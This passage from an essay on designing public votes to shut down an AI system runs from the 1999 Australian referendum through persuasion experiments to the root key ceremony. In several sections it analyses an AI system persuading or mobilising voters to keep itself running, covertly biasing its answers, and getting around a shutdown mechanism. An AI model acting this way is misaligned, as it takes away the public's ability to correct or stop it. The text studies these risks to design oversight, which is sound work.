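- Model C: the prime minister would choose, and a small council of elders would make the appointment.
- Model D: the prime minister would propose one candidate, the leader of the opposition would second the nomination, and two-thirds of parliament would have to approve it.

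Delegates voted in rounds and dropped the least popular model after each of the first two. The Constitutional Convention's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1998) for 12 February lists the totals and each delegate's vote.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (elected from a shortlist) | 27 | 30 | – | – |
| B (elected after a petition) | 4 | – | – | – |
| C (council of elders) | 30 | 31 | 22 | 32 |
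| D (two-thirds of parliament) | 59 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| Keep the monarchy | – | – | 43 | – |
| No model | 31 | 32 | 12 | 43 |
| Abstained | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Popular election went out in the second round by a single vote. Nine of the 31 delegates who backed the council of elders in that round, including Howard's proxy, switched to the monarchy when the third round offered it, and switched back when the fourth round did not. Without those nine votes, the council would have gone out and popular election would have stayed in. The nine may have thought the council was the closest thing to the existing system. Delegates who wanted no republic therefore helped to decide which republic the voters would see, though their votes probably did not change the final outcome, because Model D had nearly twice as much support as Model A and many of the council's other supporters disliked popular election.

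Model D finished with 73 votes out of 151, three short of a majority. Paul Tully, who wanted an elected president, called the result "a fraud on the people of Australia". The next day delegates endorsed the model by 73 to 57, with 22 abstaining. Some of the abstainers wanted an elected president and expected this model to lose at a referendum. They hoped for a second referendum on their own model, which Australia has not held. Howard accepted the delegates' result and promised a referendum on Model D.

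### One answer to two questions

Some delegates wanted to separate the two decisions. In the Constitutional Convention's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1998) for 13 February, Tim Costello, a Baptist minister, said that people should first say whether they wanted a republic. He compared asking about models to asking cyclists whether they enjoyed riding only if they could have one particular brand of bicycle. The day before, Kim Beazley, the Labor leader, had argued for uniting behind whichever model won, because only removing the monarch would be permanent and Australians could change the rest later. That was a sensible argument for compromise, but it required supporters of an elected president to believe that politicians would ever offer them another vote.

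Howard's government controlled the wording. Its first version asked about a president appointed by two-thirds of parliament and did not mention the Queen, so voters could have missed the main thing they would be removing. Republicans objected, several of Howard's senior ministers were republicans, and the government needed other parties' votes in the Senate. On 9 August 1999 the Prime Minister's Office (1999) announced a new version. The AEC's *1999 Referendum* (2011) records that the final question asked voters to approve a law making Australia a republic, "with the Queen and Governor-General being replaced by a President" whom two-thirds of parliament would appoint.

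That wording was accurate, but it made voters give a single answer on both whether to become a republic and how to choose the president. Someone who wanted to elect the president could vote Yes and let politicians choose, or vote No and keep the Queen. Monarchists ran the No campaign together with some republicans who wanted an elected president. The campaign attacked a "politicians' republic" and told people who wanted to elect the president to hold out for that. The government gave the official Yes and No committees 7.5 million Australian dollars each, and two well-known supporters of popular election sat on the No committee.

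The proposal needed a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. It won 45.1 per cent of the vote and lost in every state. Higley and McAllister report what voters afterwards named as their first choice.

| First choice | All voters | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| President elected by the people | 55% | 60% | 49% |
| President appointed by parliament | 21% | 39% | 3% |
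| Queen and governor-general | 24% | 1% | 48% |

The survey found as many Yes voters as No voters, so it overstates republican support a little. Weighting the answers to match the real result gives about 54, 19 and 27 per cent. An elected president was still the first choice of a majority, and would have beaten either alternative if everybody had voted for what they preferred. Voters could not choose that option because the convention had eliminated it.

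### Why the republic lost

Charnock (2001) found in *National identity, partisanship and populist protest as factors* that people who wanted to elect the president contributed as much to the defeat as monarchists did. McAllister likewise stresses in *Elections Without Cues* that three-quarters of the electorate wanted to replace the Queen but could not agree on how.

Higley and McAllister compared this explanation with others based on the influence of parties and leaders, voters' understanding of the proposal, their feelings about Britain, and their hopes and fears about the change. Feelings about Britain had the most consistent influence, but they made no significant difference to whether someone was a republican who voted No, a group that made up 22 per cent of the sample. Attachment to Britain therefore explains why there were monarchists, but not why these republicans voted No.

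Leaders mattered too, though mainly those who ran the two campaigns. Labor was divided over how to choose a president and Howard's coalition over whether to have one, so neither gave its supporters a clear lead. Through 1997 and 1998, about half of voters supported the republic and a third supported the monarchy. Support for the republic rose early in 1999, then fell during the campaigns, and dropped below support for the monarchy only in the last two polls. Australians had also approved only eight of the 44 constitutional changes put to them in the twentieth century. People who like an idea in general often turn against a specific version of it, so a proposal for an elected president might have lost as well, particularly with leaders of both main parties against it.

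Another explanation is that voters did not know enough. Two weeks before the referendum, a random sample of 347 Australians spent a weekend in a Deliberative Poll, where they received balanced briefings, discussed the issue in small groups and questioned experts from both sides. *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, by Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that their average score on five factual questions rose from 39 to 70 per cent, and their support for the referendum proposal rose from 57 to 73 per cent. First-choice support for an elected president fell from 51.5 to 20.5 per cent, apparently because many participants came to think an election would make the office political. Support for a president appointed by parliament rose from 21 to 64 per cent.

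Participedia's *Deliberative Polling® on the Referendum to make Australia a Republic* (2022) repeats the researchers' conclusion that a better-informed electorate would have voted Yes, along with their warning not to take the exact margin too seriously. The participants were slightly more supportive of the proposal than non-participants to begin with, and they spent the weekend away from the advertising. Still, a swing of that size is hard to dismiss. It also complicates the complaint about the missing option, because the most popular model before the weekend was one of the least popular after it. A ballot that reflected public opinion in September might therefore have offered the wrong choice by the end of October.

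I would not want a shutdown vote to depend on an answer as ambiguous as Australia's. Suppose the ballot in the winter example asked whether to replace the existing system with one run by the energy ministry. People who distrusted the ministry would vote No alongside people who liked the existing system, and the company could claim that the public had endorsed that system.

### How the order of votes can pick the winner

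In Australia, one option was most people's favourite. When no option is, whoever arranges the votes has even more power. Suppose 100 electors are deciding whether to keep an AI system (K), replace it with a successor (R), or switch it off with no replacement (O).

| Electors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | K | R | O |
| 25 | R | O | K |
| 40 | O | K | R |

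The 40 might be people who want no AI in charge of the grid but would rather have a system whose faults they know than a new one. If people vote on two options at a time, K beats R by 75 to 25, R beats O by 60 to 40, and O beats K by 65 to 35, so every option loses to another. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Condorcet who proved the jury theorem.

If the ballot has only two options, its author can decide the outcome by choosing what to put against K. Voters would keep the system if the alternative were to replace it, but would switch it off if that were the alternative. Holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, does not prevent this.

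| First vote | Second vote | Winner if people vote sincerely | Winner if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| K against R | K against O | O | R |
| R against O | R against K | K | O |
| O against K | O against R | R | K |

When people vote sincerely, the option held back until the second vote always wins. The last column shows who wins when everyone knows the others' preferences and plans accordingly. In the first row, for example, the 35 who like K best can see that K would lose to O in the second vote, so they help R win the first vote, because R can beat O. Looking ahead changes which order the agenda-setter should choose, but any of the three options can still win.

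Cycles may be rare in practice. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several authors who argue this, though the question is still open. A cycle cannot occur if the options can be put in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options, this requires that at least one of them is nobody's last choice. In the example, each option is somebody's last choice. If the 40 ranked R second instead of K, R would beat K by 65 to 35 and O by 60 to 40, and the cycle would disappear.

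List and colleagues measured how closely people's rankings fitted such a line before and after Deliberative Polls. The fit improved, especially on issues that people had not thought much about. Discussion before a shutdown vote could therefore make a cycle less likely even if it did not bring people closer to agreement.

### McKelvey's theorem

Real ballots often bundle several decisions. A proposal to renew a system's permission might specify how many services it runs and how long the permission lasts. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes on such packages, where each voter prefers packages closer to their own ideal. Unless the voters' ideals balance in an unusual way, no package can beat every other. McKelvey proved that a chain of majority votes can then lead from any package to any other, including one that almost everybody dislikes.

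The theorem proves that the chain exists, not that real votes will follow it or that anybody will find it. To exploit the chain, an agenda-setter would have to know what voters want and be free to keep making new proposals, and the voters would have to judge each proposal without thinking about the next. The theorem also requires at least two dimensions. If the only issue is how many services the system runs, the median voter's ideal, with half of the voters on either side, beats every alternative.

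A shutdown procedure should therefore fix a short list of options and the number of rounds in advance. This prevents a long chain of proposals, but an agenda-setter can still have power with only three options, as the cycle among K, R and O shows.

### A bad offer and a worse default

An agenda-setter can also get a favourable result without a cycle if rejecting the offer would hurt the voters. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this in 1978 using an official who wants a large budget and voters who can only accept or reject the official's proposal. Their model applies easily to an AI company that writes the terms for renewing its own system.

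Suppose the issue is what percentage of public services the system runs. The median voter's ideal is $m$, the default if the vote fails is $q$, and voters prefer whichever figure is closer to their ideal. If $q$ is below $m$, the median voter will accept anything up to

$$2m - q$$

because that is as far above the ideal as the default is below it. Let the median voter's ideal be 30 per cent, and suppose the company wants to run as much as it can.

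| What happens if the vote fails | Most the company can get |
|---|---|
| Everything goes off (0%) | 60% |
| A small standby service runs (20%) | 40% |
| The median voter's ideal applies (30%) | 30% |
| The system carries on as before (70%) | 70%, by proposing nothing |

The first row shows a serious problem with rules under which permission expires unless voters renew it. The company wants a vote because its permission will otherwise expire, just as Pinochet needed one. But if the company also writes the question, it can make voters choose between too much AI and a blackout. A standby service weakens that threat, and letting someone else write the renewal terms or allowing rival proposals on the ballot weakens it further.

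Opponents of the system can use the same tactic. If the system runs 70 per cent of services by default and a campaign group offers only a complete shutdown, a median voter whose ideal is 30 per cent will accept, because zero is closer to 30 than 70 is. The group gets a total shutdown even though that voter wanted to keep nearly half of the system's current work.

Howard's position was different again, because he preferred the status quo. Someone in that position wins if most voters like the proposal even less. But republicans at the convention, not Howard, chose the model, partly because they thought a proposal for an elected president would fail.

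### Voting in two stages

Costello's idea of asking about the principle first had a recent precedent. In September 1992 New Zealanders voted on whether to change their electoral system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district won the seat. On the same ballot, they could separately choose which of four alternatives they preferred. About 85 per cent voted for change, and about 70 per cent of those who chose an alternative picked mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), which gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes. In a binding referendum in November 1993, MMP beat the existing system by 54 to 46 per cent.

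The two stages let people reject the old system without agreeing on a new one, and the final vote still let them change their minds once they knew what the new one would be. Mike Rann, a delegate in Canberra, told the Constitutional Convention that New Zealanders had chosen MMP only because politicians opposed it. That explanation is probably too simple, but it was a fair warning that Australians might reject a model because politicians liked it.

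New Zealand's method took 14 months, which is far too long if a system is cutting off electricity. It also cannot remove a cycle. In the example with K, R and O, 65 electors would vote for change if they voted sincerely, and R would beat O in the choice of alternative. K would then beat R in the final vote, so the system would still be running even though 65 electors had voted to change it.

A ranked ballot is quicker because electors rank all the options on one day, and officials then work out which option would win each pairing. If one option beats all the others, it wins. If there is a cycle, the rules need a way to break it, such as choosing the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. In the example that would be O, which loses only to R, by 60 to 40. The tie-break also favours somebody, but if the rules fix it years in advance, nobody can know whom. However, the result is harder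 to explain, and the losers may suspect a trick.

### Testing the words and fixing the date

Independent testing can catch a misleading question. Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish government proposed asking, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The UK's Electoral Commission tested the question on members of the public and concluded that the opening words could nudge people towards Yes. The ballot instead asked, "Should Scotland be an independent country?"

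Testing of this kind usually takes about 12 weeks. Testing a standard shutdown question before any emergency, with blanks for the system's name and the services it runs, could avoid this delay. Testers would probably have objected to Howard's first wording, but they could have done little about the final version, which was clear and still forced republicans to choose between two options they disliked. Someone independent therefore needs to check the options as well as the wording.

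Choosing the date of a vote is another source of power. Howard's promise set a deadline but let the government pick the day, and the referendum came 21 months after the convention. A fixed date would prevent an operator or a government from waiting for a favourable poll. But the operator would then know exactly when to behave well. It could postpone a risky update until the week after the vote, or cut its prices the month before. The rules would also have to allow an earlier vote in an emergency.

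### Dismissing a leader by choosing another

Germany's 1949 constitution allows the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. This procedure, called a constructive vote of no confidence, requires a split opposition to agree on a replacement first. In the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended in 1933, parties that agreed on little else could join forces to bring down a government and then fail to form another.

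The Bundestag has used it against a chancellor twice. In April 1972 Rainer Barzel needed 249 votes to replace Willy Brandt and got 247. East Germany's secret police had bribed at least one of the deputies whose votes could have changed the result. The next day Brandt's budget failed on a 247 to 247 tie, so the rule had kept in office a chancellor who could not pass a budget. An election that November gave Brandt a clear majority. In September 1982 the Free Democrats, a small party, left Helmut Schmidt's coalition, and on 1 October they helped elect Helmut Kohl by 256 votes to 235. Kohl took over the same day, so the country was never without a government.

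Requiring a replacement to be ready before voters could switch off an AI system that runs hospitals would ensure that something could still schedule operations. It would also prevent people with incompatible plans for replacing the system from voting together to shut it down and leaving the country without one.

### Whether a successor rule protects a dangerous system

Such a rule could also keep a dangerous system running. In the example, 65 of the 100 electors would rather have nothing than K, but under a constructive vote the only alternative is R, and K beats R by 75 to 25. Much the same happened in the Australian referendum, where most voters wanted to remove the Queen, but she stayed because they could not unite behind the proposed replacement.

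An operator could exploit this by ensuring that no good successor exists. It might buy competitors, keep records in a format that no other system can read, or persuade the government to close the old control rooms. Even an honest operator has little reason to help a rival prepare. If only one other company has a working system, that company becomes the agenda-setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, and the more voters fear the current system, the worse the terms they will accept to replace it.

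The successor may be no safer either. If both systems use the same underlying model, replacing one with the other leaves the fault in place. A rushed replacement might have new faults that nobody has had time to find.

Germany always needs a chancellor, but a country does not always need an AI system to do a particular job. Switching off a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits is an inconvenience, and requiring a successor first would protect only the company. Leaving a power grid without a system would do much more harm. Suppose an outage does 10 units of damage a week, and a dangerous system would do 200. Stopping the system with no replacement is worthwhile if the probability that it is dangerous is above 5 per cent. If a standby service, perhaps with human operators and older software, reduces the damage from the outage to 2 units a week, stopping is worthwhile above 1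 per cent.

Requiring a standby successor therefore makes sense before the system goes into service, when the operator needs permission and has a reason to cooperate. The operator could pay for the successor without controlling it, and engineers could run the service on it for a day each year to check that it works. If it failed, the operator would lose its permission to expand, but voters would keep their right to stop the system.

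The supporters of an elected president in Canberra had attached a draft that combined both approaches. If an absolute majority of the House of Representatives named a new prime minister, the old one would have to leave office at once. If it voted no confidence without naming anyone, the prime minister would have three days to respond, for example by resigning or getting the vote reversed. An AI procedure would need to do the opposite and act fastest when no successor has been named, because danger is the best reason to act before one is ready. Voters or emergency officials could suspend the system immediately and put the standby in charge, and a ranked ballot some weeks later could decide whether to restore the system, replace it or do without it. The system would stay off until that ballot produced a result, so its owner would gain nothing by delaying the choice of a successor.

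## Experiments on chatbots that persuade voters

Even with a fair ballot, some electors will ask an AI system to help them decide. In the winter example, suppose the system that runs the grid also answers residents' questions about bills, pensions and hospital appointments. Before a shutdown vote, some residents will ask it whether to switch it off. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how much a chatbot can change people's political opinions. The effects were large in paid surveys and much smaller when people used a chatbot in the ordinary way.

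### Conversations before elections

Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Over three rounds of messages, the model stayed polite and tailored its case to the participant's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

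According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported a changed voting intention. The vote most similar to a shutdown vote was a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the effect also reached double digits. People probably hold weaker opinions about an unfamiliar proposal than they do about Donald Trump.

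### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be persuasive moved participants 8.3 points more than a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, while those told to appeal to participants' moral values moved them less than those told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

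Training mattered more than model size. Adding a second program that picked the most persuasive of a dozen draft replies raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Either side in a shutdown campaign could therefore run an effective persuasive chatbot without help from a leading laboratory.

The most persuasive models were less accurate. Overall, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, which moved people by about 16 points, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims.

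Listeners seem unable to filter out false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that their partner had lied. The study mainly compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved listeners 4.6 points further.

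The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

In experiments with 10,417 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

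### How long it lasts, and whether people act

The effects fade over time, but part of them lasts. About a third remained after a month in the US election experiment, and 36 to 42 per cent in the large British study. Chen and colleagues found that more than half the effect of a conversation about immigration remained after five weeks. The contest with debaters had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

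Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from mobilising people who already supported the cause.

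### When nobody pays people to talk politics

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers arranged a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose the subject. They built an assistant and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

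When support for a payment of \$1,500 a month is treated as a vote, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points.

Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the assistant rarely had an opportunity to attempt it. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage mentions. The mentions were also brief, and users who saw more of them were no more persuaded. Some users noticed something wrong. As a group, they rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

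A determined company might build a more persuasive assistant than the one Velez and colleagues tested. They changed only the assistant's instructions, not its training, and kept its arguments restrained. But they chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. These experiments recorded opinions, intentions and signatures, not how people voted. For comparison with real campaigns, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

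### The swing in a shutdown vote

These figures give a rough idea of what a system could do to a vote on itself. Let $W$ be the share of voters who favour a shutdown at the start, $t$ the share of those voters who have an open conversation with the system about it, and $e$ the share of these who then switch sides. The shutdown side loses $Wte$ of the vote, and its lead shrinks by twice that. It loses the vote if

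$$t > \frac{W - \tfrac{1}{2}}{We}$$

Suppose 52 per cent of voters favour a shutdown, and 21 per cent of the supporters who talk to the system switch sides. The order still passes with 50.9 per cent if a tenth of supporters talk to it, but fails with 49.3 per cent if a quarter do. The calculation counts only conversations with supporters, because people who oppose the shutdown are already on the system's side. The 21-point figure fits here because the chatbot in that experiment argued against each participant's own view.

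The table applies the formula to four votes from earlier sections. It shows what share of the winning side would have had to talk to a persuasive chatbot just before polling day for the other side to win. The three rates come from the basic income experiment, from Canada and Poland, and from the United States.

| Vote | Winning share | If 21% switch | If 10% switch | If 4% switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
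| Bolivia, 2016 | 51.3% | 12% | 25% | 63% |
| New Zealand, 1993 | 54% | 35% | 74% | Impossible |
| Australia, 1999 | 54.9% | 42% | 89% | Impossible |
| Chile, 1988 | 56% | 51% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the conversations had taken place a month earlier and a third of the effect had survived, even the highest rate of persuasion could have reversed only Bolivia's result, and only if 36 per cent of No voters had taken part. Covert persuasion at the measured rate of 1 point could not have reversed any of the four results. At the top of its confidence interval, 3.7 points, it could have reversed Bolivia's if about 68 per cent of No voters had used the system.

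It is harder to estimate how many people would talk to a system about its own dismissal. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. If every user held ten conversations a week for eight weeks and topics were distributed at random, about a third of users would discuss the election at least once, and fewer than one in a hundred would ask how to vote. The true shares are probably lower, because many of these conversations come from the same politically engaged people, who are also the hardest to persuade. But a vote on the system itself would come up more often than an ordinary election, because any question about a power cut or a late pension would be an opportunity to raise it.

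A system could also win by raising turnout among its supporters, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 52 of every 100 eligible voters want to stop it and 48 want to keep it, and half of each group votes, so the order passes by 26 to 24. In the first experiment, a conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. If it raised turnout among the system's supporters by as much, the system could reverse the result by reaching a third of them. The real effect would probably be smaller, because voting takes more effort than filling in an online form.

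### Judging a system that knows more than its judges

A more capable system might also leave voters unable to tell whether it was governing them well. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost imagines a superintelligent system that has a limited public role, tries to do its job and needs periodic reauthorisation, then examines it as political theorists would examine a central bank or a court.

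When one check on a central bank is weak, others can still work. A bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators with their own economists can question its governor about inflation, and the government can appoint someone else. Rost argues that three requirements weaken together when those in power are far more capable than the people they govern, because all three depend on those people's ability to judge them. Legitimacy requires that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision, accountability requires that overseers can assess performance, and contestation requires that people can tell when to challenge a decision and do so effectively.

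The loss of independence makes missed failures much more likely. If three independent checks each catch a serious failure 70 per cent of the time, all three miss it in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. That rises to 30 per cent if they all depend on one judgement that is right 70 per cent of the time.

Rost describes a different way revocation can fail. Voters might judge the system correctly but be unable to remove it because it can get around the shutdown mechanism. A shutdown vote is vulnerable to both failures.

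One reply is that people often dismiss experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, by looking at results. A football club's owner can sack a manager who keeps losing without understanding tactics. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave this idea a theoretical basis. He argued that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by their own reasons, when they follow it, and they can check that from its record. Rost calls this the most promising defence of AI in government but sees two difficulties. The system's actions may change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it. The system may also foresee how people will measure its performance and influence the measurements.

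The reply works well for some failures. Residents of the two dark districts know the power is off, whatever the system tells them. The reply works less well if the system says it cut off two districts to save the other forty, because checking that requires a model of the grid, and the system may have the only good one. The reply also fails for rare disasters. A system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years.

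Today's systems are much closer to Rost's central bank than to the imagined superintelligence, so judging them by results is still practical if somebody protects the evidence. People other than the operator should measure the outcomes, using instruments the system does not control. Running one region without the system would also give voters a comparison. Rost similarly suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess its results.

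### Faster petitions and campaigns

AI could affect popular votes in ways other than persuasion. In January 2026, the political scientist David Altman argued in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that it will make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent. A language model can draft a legally sound proposal in seconds, and campaign software can direct volunteers to the people most likely to sign. Fake accounts can create the impression of a mass movement. Altman worries that unions, charities and community groups, which need time to meet and agree, will not keep up, and that voters will stop having a common debate.

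The warning about petitions fits the evidence that chatbots can raise signature numbers. A requirement such as Taiwan's 10 per cent may have been hard to meet when volunteers had to persuade each signer themselves, but it could become a formality. Altman's claim that personalised messages are vastly more effective than broadcast ones fits the evidence less well, because personalisation added less than half a point in the large British study.

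Altman proposes remedies including labels on AI-generated political content, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, independent audits, publicly funded fact-checking tools and a compulsory cooling-off period between a petition's success and the vote. Persuasive effects fade, which gives the cooling-off period some support, provided that the chatbots do not keep campaigning during it. Labels look like a weaker defence against persuasion, because Chen and colleagues had a chatbot present itself as human to some people and as an AI to others, and found no difference in its effect.

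### Limits on the system during the campaign

The simplest campaign limit would forbid the system to argue about its own dismissal. If someone asked about the vote, it would give only the polling hours and the electoral commission's leaflet. The basic income experiment is good evidence for such a rule, because the rule would prevent the kind of open conversations that shifted opinion by 21 points. Covert persuasion would remain possible, but its measured effect was small, and inspectors could look for it by sending the same questions before and during the campaign and comparing the answers. Some breaches would be obvious to ordinary users, as in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. A bias introduced gradually through training would be harder to detect.

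Keeping the system silent could deprive voters of information they need, such as which hospitals would lose power in a sudden shutdown. The operator could submit that information in writing, and the commission could have engineers check it before publishing it. The silence rule would also have to cover the operator's other products, or the company could campaign through a different chatbot.

Campaigners on both sides could still use their own chatbots. Capping the length and speed of replies, as in the debating experiment, would remove much of the chatbots' advantage. But they would still be as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater and, unlike the debater, could talk to a million people at once.

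Rival AI advisers might counter a persuasive system by giving voters the other side. The US election experiment showed that chatbots can move people in either direction, but it did not show that two opposing chatbots would cancel each other out. The pro-Harris model had more than twice the effect of the pro-Trump one, and Chen, Kalla and Le found that arguments for a policy worked better than arguments against it. Two advisers built on the same model might also share its errors, and a competitor that supplied an adviser would have a commercial interest in the result. A rival would be more useful for checking the system's claims than for making an equal number of its own, because people respond to the number of claims and seldom notice false ones.

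An assembly chosen by lot could meet without using any AI, with briefings on paper and witnesses in person. Organisers can keep a few hundred people away from a chatbot for several weeks, but not millions. Judging by the experiments, well over half of any earlier persuasion would usually fade in that time. The briefings would then have great influence, as they did in Australia's Deliberative Poll. They could still mislead the assembly if their figures came from the system's own records, so it would need independent measurements. The assembly's verdict could go to every household before the vote, though the other voters would still have had months of contact with the system.

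If a trigger fixed before any dispute, such as a stated number of hours without power, automatically started a vote, the system could not prevent the vote by persuading people not to sign a petition. Rost's warning about measurements applies here too, so the trigger should be observable by the public or recorded by an independent meter. The same trigger could also automatically suspend the system and put a standby in charge, so that the suspended system could not talk to voters while they decide.

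## The internet's root key ceremony: an order a machine can check

Suppose the electors in the winter example vote to stop the system, and a shutdown order arrives in the control room. The night engineer has to decide whether it came from the electoral commission or from somebody who wants a blackout. If the system is supposed to obey the order by itself, it has to make the same distinction. Internet engineers have dealt with a version of this problem since 2010. Computers worldwide have to recognise genuine instructions from the top of the internet's address system without a human checking them. They do it by checking a digital signature, and the key that makes the signature is kept in a guarded room that its owners normally open only with outsiders present.

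### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message and a secret number, the private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes.

A toy version of RSA, the method the root key uses, shows how. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The result of each calculation is the remainder after division by 33. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the power 7, which gives 16,384 and a remainder of 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16, which gives 4,096 and a remainder of 4, the original message. If a forger changes the message to 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

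The forger could find the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, which no published method can split fast enough to be useful. Real signers also first run the text through a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short number, so changing one word makes the signature invalid.

A valid signature shows that somebody who could use the private key signed exactly this message. The signer may still have been lying or coerced.

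### Who can use the root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A forged answer can send a bank's customers to a thief's website. Security extensions called DNSSEC guard against this with a chain of signatures, in which the root's key is used to verify the key of .org, which is used to verify the key of example.org. The chain must start with a public key that the checking computer already has, and IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* identifies this as the root key signing key. IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is part of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names.

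The private half of the key stays inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Staff never connect the devices to a network, and a device can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Each site has seven outsiders called crypto officers. Each officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, which holds a card that helps activate the device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers for activation, from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records.

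Another seven outsiders hold smart cards that can help decrypt a backup if a disaster destroys the devices. Recovery takes five of those seven, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. The 21 people named in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, China and Iceland.

Four times a year, some of the crypto officers travel to one of the two sites and help IANA's staff sign the keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes a scripted procedure in which a witness initials each step and notes the time. External auditors attend, and IANA broadcasts the event live and posts the footage. Like the parallel counts in Chile, the ceremony lets people who distrust the organisers check the work themselves.

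### Splitting a secret between several people

Giving seven people a copy of a password would let any one of them use it alone, while cutting it into seven pieces would make it useless if one piece were lost. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to avoid both problems, using the fact that two points determine a straight line.

If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is $y = 7 + 3x$. The three holders each get one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). If the first and third holders meet, they can calculate the slope as $(16 - 10)/(3 - 1) = 3$, then go back one step from (1, 10) to find $y = 7$ at $x = 0$. Any other pair would get the same answer.

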